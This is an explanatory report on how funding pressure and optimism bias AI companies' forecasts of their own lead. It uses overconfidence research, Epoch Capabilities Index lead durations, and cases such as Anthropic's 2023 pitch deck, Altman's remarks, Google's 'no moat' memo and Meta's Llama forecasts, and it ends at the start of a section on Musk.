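# How funding pressure and founder optimism bias AI companies' forecasts of their own lead

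## What do AI companies predict about their own lead, and how can such predictions be wrong?

Companies that build advanced AI models regularly predict how they will rank against their rivals. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the company's next model, Llama 4, to be at the forefront of the field (Free Malaysia Today, *Meta plans to invest US$60 billion or more in AI this year*, 2025). Meta released Llama 4 that April, and critics widely panned it (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

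People outside the companies act on such predictions. Investors put money into a company partly because they expect it to win, and some proposals for AI safety depend on which company is ahead and by how much. Outsiders need to know why forecasts go wrong to judge how much to discount them, and the same mistaken forecast can come from sincere optimism, salesmanship, ignorance about rivals or bad luck.

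### Lead, moat and timeline

A *lead* is the number of months a rival needs to match a company's best model. If one company releases a model in March and its rival has nothing as good until July, the lead is four months. A *moat* is anything that stops rivals from closing a lead or taking customers, such as capital, chips, data or distribution. A *timeline* is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated capability, whoever builds it.

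Companies often don't separate predictions about when a technology will arrive from predictions about their own position, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, reports that Zuckerberg said in a January 2025 podcast interview that "probably in 2025" Meta "as well as the other companies" in the field would have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer. He gave a timeline but didn't say which company would lead. Whether coding agents reached that level by the end of 2025 is arguable, but Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes agents doing valuable work in software. Kahn notes that Meta was still listing coding among its "current performance gaps" in April 2026. Zuckerberg was roughly right about the technology but wrong about Meta's position.

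Meta is also an example of a company with a moat but no lead. It planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it could put an assistant in front of everyone who uses WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook, however good the model was. OpenAI had a lead but no moat, and *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reports that rivals had largely caught up by October 2024. A Google memo from April 2023 was titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) replies that AI is a race, so what matters is who stays ahead, not who has a moat. If that is right, a company's value depends even more on a forecast of its lead, because nothing else protects that value.

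The most quoted forecast in the industry contains all three claims. It comes from Anthropic's pitch deck in early 2023, when the company was raising $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. According to AIwire (2023), Anthropic wrote that its models could begin to automate large portions of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The first part is a timeline, and the second assumes that some company will have a lead and predicts that rivals will be unable to close it. Anthropic did not write that it would be the leader, though an investor reading a pitch deck would presumably draw that conclusion. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the other two were right.

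### The companies and their audiences

Six companies or groups matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed and sell access to them (Fortune, 2026). Meta built its reputation on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but kept its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, largely in-house. The sixth is a group of Chinese developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, the best known abroad.

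Commentators disagree about which companies lead today. In late November, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, that the frontier was a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He reported that their best public models were tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google as the two contenders and described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning that it might have to raise money at a lower valuation than before. Parekh started from model scores and Pejic from financing. A company that wants to call itself the leader can similarly choose which measure to use.

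A company's forecast of its own lead also has several audiences. Investors want to hear that the company will win. Recruits want to join the winner. In a June 2025 memo to Meta's staff, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took "for Meta to lead the way". Customers look at the benchmark tables that companies publish at a launch, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores in them. Officials care about national position, and Zuckerberg promised in his spending announcement to "extend American technology leadership".

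Rivals also hear what an AI company predicts about its lead. When asked in India in 2023 whether a small team with $10 million could build something like ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", according to Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman’s Last Visit*. If would-be competitors believe such a statement, some of them will not start, so the speaker has a reason to make it whether or not it is true.

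One text can serve several of these audiences at once. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues this about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On that reading, a warning that China is catching up expresses a geopolitical concern and also makes the next funding round feel patriotic. The article is an opinion piece that infers motive from timing (Anthropic was reportedly seeking tens of billions of dollars that summer), but it does show why forecasts are hard to sort neatly by audience.

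### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had all called "overconfidence". *Overestimation* is thinking one's performance is better than it is. *Overplacement* is thinking one ranks higher than one does. *Overprecision* is being surer of an estimate than the evidence justifies.

Suppose a company expects its next model to score 180 on the ECI and its rival's next model to score 172. When the models come out, its own scores 176 and the rival's scores 175.

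The company has overestimated itself by 4 points. The rival's score plays no part in that figure.

For overplacement, Moore and Healy take the advantage a person expects and subtract the advantage the person really has:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected rival score) − (actual own score − actual rival score)

The error here is (180 − 172) − (176 − 175), or 7 points. Four points come from the company overrating its own model and three from underrating the rival's. If the rival gains two points a month, the company expected a lead of four months and got about two weeks.

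A forecast can show overprecision only if it includes a range. Suppose the company also announces a range for its lead each year for ten years, and is 90% sure of each one. About nine of the ten ranges should contain the true figure. If only five do, the company was overprecise, even if its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The three errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for accurately predicting their own score and another participant's. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by an average of 0.79 points but underestimated their scores relative to the other participant's by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores but overestimated their relative scores by 0.48 points. Overprecision occurred at every level of difficulty. The ranges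 people were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time. So evidence that a company overrates its own progress does not establish that it overrates its rank.

A company's forecast of its own lead depends mainly on placement, meaning how it rates itself relative to a rival. If the invented company correctly predicts its own score of 176 but expects 172 from a rival that reaches 175, it still overplaces itself by 3 points. If it instead overrates both models by the same amount, perhaps because it expects all of AI to advance faster than it does, the two errors cancel and its forecast of the lead is correct. Enthusiasm about AI in general therefore cannot explain a company's belief that it will be ahead. The error has to come from the comparison, which the company makes without seeing its competitor's unreleased work.

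### Four explanations for a wrong forecast

The simplest explanation is *sincere optimism*, meaning that the speaker believes the forecast but is more optimistic than their own evidence warrants. If this is the main cause, private forecasts should match public ones, companies should stake their own money on them, and the optimism should persist even where the speaker gains nothing from it. Meta's spending in 2025 partly fits this explanation. It raised its investment above the previous year's $38–40 billion, which is a lot to spend in support of a claim it didn't believe. But a company that feared it was falling behind might spend just as much.

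*Strategic exaggeration* means stating a forecast more favourable than the one the speaker believes. The best evidence would be a gap between what executives write to one another and what they announce. Without that evidence, one could check whether forecasts change with the audience, become more optimistic before a funding round, and become more cautious where false statements carry legal penalties. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its sale of shares to the public, is one such cautious document. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company claims in the filing that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", that is, using AI to improve AI. This is much more cautious than its 2023 pitch deck, but the two documents are more than three years apart, and Anthropic may simply have changed its mind.

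*One-sided information* can lead a company to misjudge its lead without optimism or dishonesty. A company knows its own unreleased models in detail but learns about a rival's model mostly when it is released, so the *release delay*, the time between having a model internally and making it public, hides part of the competition. Moore and Healy build their theory on this asymmetry. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. People who do better than they expected therefore conclude that they have beaten the others, and those who do worse conclude that they have lost. If this accounts for most of the error, companies should sometimes underestimate their rank, and the mistakes should shrink once rivals publish. A consistent bias towards "we are ahead", in bad years as well as good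 ones, would count against this explanation.

Company leaders can also lack accurate information about their own models. After the trouble over Llama 4's customised benchmark tests, two people said that Zuckerberg had not been briefed on the tests and was upset, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. A chief executive whose staff report only good results may sincerely repeat a figure that someone lower in the company knows is flattering. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell honest error from exaggeration, because the person speaking is not the one who shaded the numbers.

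The remaining possibility is *bad luck or noise*. Training a frontier model is uncertain, and a forecaster who gives something a 70% chance should be wrong three times in ten. If luck is the cause, errors should fall on both sides and average out over many forecasts. A single failure is hardly evidence for any one explanation, so all four remain open for Llama 4.

Companies' forecasts of their own lead can be checked for overconfidence before the results are in. Leaving ties aside, only one company can be first at a time. If five companies each put their chance of being first next December at 40%, the chances add up to 200%, so at least some of the five are overestimating their chances. Bad luck cannot explain a total above 100%. The check does not show whether the companies believe their figures, and it requires numerical forecasts, which companies seldom give.

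### What makes a prediction scorable

Days after his post about Llama 4, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's earnings call that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). The post was a forecast, and it proved wrong. The statement on the call was a target, which a company can miss without having said anything false. A company may sensibly aim for first place while privately giving itself a one-in-five chance. Mobile World Live reports that he also predicted on the same call that 2025 would be the year an AI assistant reached more than a billion people. Investors could easily have remembered both this forecast and the target as promises. The line to staff about superintelligence "coming into sight" is a slogan, because no later event could contradict it.

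An outsider can score a prediction only if it has a date and an event that different people would measure in the same way. Altman's "totally hopeless" remark has neither. When he returned to India in February 2025, he said the remark had perhaps been taken out of context and referred to costs at "a very specific time", Storyboard18 reports. He may well have meant that, and the original remark is too vague for anyone to show otherwise. Anthropic's pitch deck is somewhat easier to score because it names the model years 2025 and 2026, but "too far ahead" has no unit and "anyone" might or might not include OpenAI.

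The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, comes closer to good practice because it makes predictions for the year ahead and grades them the following year, including the misses. In 2024 it predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 across a range of benchmarks, and DeepSeek's R1 later did. One of its incorrect predictions was that a company would spend more than $1 billion training a single language model.

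The third requirement is a stated probability. Without one, a forecaster who was nearly certain and one who was guessing get the same score. "There is a 40% chance that Meta will have the highest-scoring public model on the ECI on 31 December 2025" would have met all three requirements.

Probabilities also make it possible to reward honesty. Moore and Healy paid their participants by a quadratic scoring rule, under which the payment in dollars is 1 + 2*p* − *w*. Here *p* is the probability the person gave to what actually happened, and *w* is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. If a founder paid by this rule privately believes that the company has a 40% chance of leading at the end of the year, reporting 40% earns $1.52 on average, claiming 70% earns $1.34, and claiming certainty earns 80 cents. Any departure from the founder's real belief lowers the expected payment.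 But when a founder raises capital, the investor decides based on the claim, a year or more before the result is known.

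## How long have leads between AI companies lasted?

Checking a company's forecast of its lead requires a record of the leads companies have actually had. The best public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has dated scores for models released since early 2023. On that index, a model has usually stayed on top for weeks, and a company for weeks or months.

### How the ECI is built

No single benchmark can track a lead for long, because models eventually score close to 100% on it and it stops telling them apart. Companies also test their models on different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI deals with both problems by borrowing item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score a model should get on a benchmark as:

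expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, or ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

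Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, finding the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. A benchmark is rated as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The results have no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the method uses no information about time, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

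All the scores come from one calculation, so new results can change earlier scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in Epoch's May 2026 data to 161.7 in its September data.

### From points to months

A gap in points can be turned into a lag in months by measuring how long ago the leading model first reached the follower's score.

On 28 May 2026, the last day of an Epoch AI study of open-weight models, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points. The highest-scoring model of any kind was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. The gap of 7.8 points was close to the study's average of 8. The top score had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind.

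Epoch's own average for January to May 2026 is four months, because Epoch counts near-ties as matches. It re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts a follower as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of those runs. If that rule counts Kimi K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which held first place until 5 February, Kimi's lag on 28 May shrinks to 3.7 months. Epoch found that requiring a strictly higher score would raise its average from four months to six.

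How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. A follower 8 points behind is about seven months behind at the faster rate and sixteen months behind at the slower one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the top score rose by 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after, which would make the same gap twelve months at the earlier rate and about six and a half at the later one.

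A founder can judge everyone's technology correctly and still get the length of a lead wrong if the pace of progress changes. Suppose a founder in 2023 correctly predicted an 8-point advantage for 2026. At the 2023 pace, that would have been a sixteen-month lead, but at the 2026 pace it would have been about seven months.

### How long each company stayed on top

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and held the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between February 2024 and July 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

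Those figures count models, and OpenAI often replaced its own. Only nine of the 17 changes moved first place from one company to another. Grouping the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI by company gives longer stays:

| Company | Model that took first place | Date | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
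| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 (to 1 September) |

OpenAI held first place on about 80% of the days in the 27 months between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. An OpenAI executive who said "we are ahead" on a random day in that period would usually have been right, but a forecast that nobody would catch up would have been wrong within eight months. The group at the top was much more stable than the order within it. Every record-setting model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none came from xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers.

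The time a company spends in first place can exaggerate how far ahead it is. Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, when the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide. A fraction of a point can also change the measured length of a lead. xAI released Grok 4 twelve weeks after OpenAI released o3. In Epoch's May 2026 data, Grok 4 scored 0.2 points higher than o3, so o3's lead lasted only those twelve weeks. In the September data, Grok 4 scored 0.2 points lower, so o3's lead lasted seven months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

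OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since September, and by late November their best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index, as Parekh reported. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, placed OpenAI second that month on its own index. A score of 174 is near the top of the 165 to 175 range that Epoch's September trend line gives for that week. Progress may have sped up again, which would make any given gap in scores equal fewer months. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change on 4 November in how it calculates the index, so some of the rise may come from the new method.

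A company may not know whether it is ahead even when it launches a model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tested its new model against the other's, because the rival model did not exist yet when they ran their tests. Anthropic had compared Fable 5.1 with an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI had compared Astra mostly with its own previous one.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

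Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best models by an average of about three months since January 2023. The gap sometimes closed, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

The four-month average from May 2026 is only weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two studies calculated their averages differently.

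Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of fourteen. This average is longer than the one for open-weight models, partly because the open-weight figure includes American models such as Llama 3.1.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports this finding and adds that Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, though none had taken and held first place.

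Seven months and "effectively closed" can both be fair descriptions, because a small difference in test scores can take a long time to make up. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's o1. State of AI quotes DeepSeek's results on three well-known tests, and R1 was slightly ahead on all of them:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
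| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

On the ECI, which draws on many more tests than MATH-500, R1 scores 139.7 and o1 scores 142.7. MATH-500 could hardly separate the two models, because at scores above 96% a large difference in capability barely changes the result. The first Chinese model to pass o1 on the ECI was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025, seven months after o1 came out.

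R1 also shows that the length of a lead depends on whether one measures it backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward-looking gap as how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. On the day of R1's release, the top score had passed R1's level only five weeks earlier, but Chinese developers needed six more months to pass o1. Epoch's averages for 2026 measure the backward-looking gap, but a company that predicts its own lead is predicting the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure until a rival catches up.

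The choice of index matters about as much. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tests of agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

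Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks favored its model even more. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but the list had little serious mathematics and nothing on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A broad index that the company did not choose is a better way to check a claimed lead, though a customer who only wants a coding agent may reasonably care more about the narrower tests.

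### What the scores miss

The ECI covers only models with enough public results, so a company's strongest unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, has no score. Epoch thinks this probably understates the gap between closed and open models. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular public tests, and some evidence suggests that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which probably makes the gap look smaller still.

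High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field.

Companies release better models only occasionally, so their measured lag depends heavily on the date of measurement. Llama 4, which Zuckerberg had expected to be at the forefront, was about seven months behind when it came out in April 2025, based on the September 2026 scores. Meta then released nothing better for a year, so its lag grew by a month every month, to almost nineteen months on 7 April 2026. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, and the lag fell to less than five months. Meta could have presented this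 drop as an astonishing recovery, although its researchers had not done all that work in a day. Anyone extrapolating from the lag on 7 April would have concluded that Meta could not catch up.

### How rivals catch up

Leads are short partly because rivals learn something from a new model even if its developer publishes no details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies with much less computing power stay close to the leaders. Researchers talk to one another and change employers. Once one company shows that something works, others know it is worth a lot of effort. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, usually called *distillation*.

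Competitors have sometimes matched or nearly matched a leading AI system within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview and scored about four points higher on the ECI. Both cases are conspicuous successes, so they don't show how long imitation typically takes.

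According to Epoch's essay, even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Distillation can make copying much faster. About 4 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, can be enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model. MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion.

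But smaller distilled copies perform worse. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. A copy with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

These methods make it easier to follow a leader than to overtake one. The leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, and they can keep their strongest systems away from rivals. They also have far more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch's essay concludes, on evidence it describes as limited, that efficiency gains probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. This fits the record so far. Followers have stayed within months of the top without reaching it, and the companies with comparable resources have taken turns in first place.

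### Commercial leads

A commercial lead, meaning more customers or revenue than any rival, can last much longer than a capability lead, because a company can lose the best score and keep its customers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for 16 days in 2025, and few businesses would have moved their software to Google and back in that time. Users have habits, companies sign contracts, and a product that comes with a phone or an office suite has an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

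Some customers prefer a cheaper model to a better one. Epoch notes in its essay that many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, are Chinese. Epoch adds that this is a little misleading, since most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

Commercial success can also help a company regain a lead in capability, because revenue and investment pay for computing power. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company that tells investors its lead will last may mean that its models will stay better, that its customers will stay, or that it can outspend whoever catches up, and we can use the ECI to test only the first of these claims.

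## How have companies' claims about their own lead turned out?

AI companies' claims to be first, or soon to be first, have mostly proved wrong or held true for only a few weeks. Several companies also confidently dismissed rivals and turned out to be wrong. More modest forecasts were more accurate, but there are few of them.

### Anthropic's pitch deck

Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as existing ones, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). Investors reading the pitch deck for its Series C funding round had to decide whether a two-year-old company could compete with OpenAI and Google. The deck claimed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If so, investors had a reason to act quickly,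 because waiting might mean missing their only chance to back a winner.

If "anyone" includes OpenAI and Google, Anthropic predicted that a leader would pull away from all its rivals. If it means only companies that were not yet competing, Anthropic predicted a leading group that no newcomer could catch, though its members could still overtake one another. The second reading fits slightly better because Anthropic wrote "companies" in the plural, and several companies can't all be too far ahead for the others to catch.

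People who follow AI safety have argued over the sentence because it seems to conflict with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told others. A hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. The writer Gwern understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Some Anthropic employees later said this was a rough strategy at the time but never an explicit commitment.

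In an online exchange about these accounts, one critic argued that Amodei must have misled somebody, since he could not be both seeking an unbeatable lead and avoiding a lead. A defender replied that newcomers may be unable to catch a company even if it doesn't release the best model. The defender suggested that AI might settle into two producers, like Intel and AMD. A newcomer could spend $10 billion to become third, and the other two could then cut their prices or release something better that they had been holding back. Another participant suggested that Anthropic could have planned to stay ahead of new entrants such as Mistral but not of OpenAI. The critic thought it strange to use "anyone" to mean only new entrants when asking investors for a billion dollars.

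The critic is probably right about how an investor would have read the sentence, but nobody in the exchange had evidence of what Anthropic meant by it.

By December 2026, no company had the kind of lead over all its rivals that the deck described. The company in first place on the ECI changed five times between January 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were level in late November. The deck's "subsequent cycles" are the generations of models after 2026, so a company could still break away in 2027.

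The prediction of a closed group has been more accurate. Every model that set a record on the index up to September came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Elon Musk started xAI in March 2023, around the time of the deck, so it is a good test of whether a rich newcomer could join them. It has come close to the top without setting a record. Still, "too far ahead" overstates a lead of a few months. A shortage of computing power seems to hold rivals back more than the head start that Anthropic described.

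Anthropic's investors did very well anyway. They valued the company at nearly $5 billion in May 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), about 235 times the $4.1 billion at which it was raising money when it wrote the deck. Investors who believed the strongest reading of the deck's forecast were wrong about the industry, but they had little reason to complain, because Anthropic did become one of the companies with the best models and they made a lot of money.

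### Altman in India and on Reddit

In June 2023 the investor Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president, asked Sam Altman where an Indian team should start to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. Altman answered, according to Zee News, that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He told them not to try, added that it was their job to try anyway, and said he believed both, which makes the remark sound more like a dare than a forecast. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, and Altman was speaking to possible competitors and the people who might fund them.

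Altman was right about the small team with $10 million that he was asked about, since no team of that kind has come near first place. If he meant that nobody could compete with OpenAI, he was wrong, because Anthropic overtook GPT-4 less than nine months later. DeepSeek's R1 is harder to classify. It came within weeks of OpenAI's best released model on the backward-looking measure, and its reportedly low cost amazed people, but DeepSeek was much larger than the team in the question.

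When he returned to India in February 2025, Altman defended a narrower claim, which the record supports. Storyboard18 reports that he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, which have learned from huge amounts of text before any further tuning.

A few days earlier, Altman was asked on Reddit whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He called R1 a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would make better ones, but added that "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune (2025).

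Both forecasts were more or less right. OpenAI made better models and spent most of the next sixteen months in first place. But Google overtook it within two months and again in November, and OpenAI never again led for a year, as it had with GPT-4. Altman didn't say how he would measure the lead. If it is measured in days in first place, the comparison with 2024 is less clear, because the lead that began with o3 lasted slightly longer than the one that began with o1-mini.

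The chief executive's public statement was unusually modest, but it was also safe, since anyone reading the news that week could see that the gap had narrowed.

### Google's "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated the memo internally in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He was writing for colleagues at a company that could pay for AI from its own profits, so he had no investors to impress. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and noted that they disagreed with it.

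Sernau's argument began with Meta's LLaMA, whose weights had leaked in March. Volunteers improved it within weeks, largely by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An add-on cost about $100 and took less than a day to train. People could also stack add-ons, whereas a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost the earlier improvements. Sernau concluded that many people making cheap changes to small models would outpace a few companies making expensive changes to large ones.

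He had some evidence for this. Vicuna's developers had reported that their model, trained for $300, roughly matched Google's chatbot Bard. Users comparing another small model, Koala, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. But these tests measured which answer a judge liked better, and judges may like two chatbots equally on everyday questions even when one is much better at difficult ones. Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect but barely softened his argument.

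He was right that technical knowledge would spread. Researchers kept changing employers, as he predicted, and rivals kept reproducing new methods within months.

His forecasts about who would win did much worse:

- He expected open-source models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless it changed its stance. OpenAI has mostly kept its best models closed, and open-weight models have trailed the frontier by three to four months on average. "Eventually" has no deadline, so the forecast is only wrong so far.
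- He thought that giant models were slowing Google down. The companies with the most computing power have shared first place ever since.
- He doubted that people would pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Fortune notes that companies selling access to closed models took more revenue than Meta did, so either the free models weren't comparable enough or customers wanted something else.
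- He named Meta the one clear winner. Llama did give Meta influence over other developers, but by August 2026 Meta had "struggled to keep up" with its closed rivals, in the words of Fortune (2026).

Sernau also wrote that Google was not positioned to win, but Google took first place twice in 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, and on this point he was right. Sernau knew his own company's problems in detail and ranked it too low, which is the opposite of overplacement.

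### Zuckerberg and Llama

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter published with Llama 3.1 that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. At the time, developers were deciding whether to build on Llama or pay for a closed model, and Meta's shareholders were watching its spending rise.

Zuckerberg's forecast was plausible when he made it, because he was right about how fast Meta was catching up. He described Llama 2 as a generation behind the frontier and Llama 3 as competitive with it, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 did match the best closed model on the ECI. Extending that trend would have put Meta ahead in 2025. But seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-mini, which he had no way of foreseeing, and the gap opened again.

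In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was still forecasting that Meta would be at the forefront. This is harder to excuse than his earlier forecast because OpenAI had already shown what reasoning models could do. The forecast was wrong for 2025, as Llama 4 came out about seven months behind the frontier, and no Meta model had set a record by September 2026.

Meta pays for its AI work mainly with advertising revenue, so Zuckerberg wasn't trying to raise a funding round when he made his forecast. The need to raise money can't fully explain forecasts like his.

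### Musk on OpenAI

Elon Musk has overrated a company he controlled, and he has also underrated companies he didn't control. OpenAI (2024), which he co-founded, released his early emails about the company while he was suing it.

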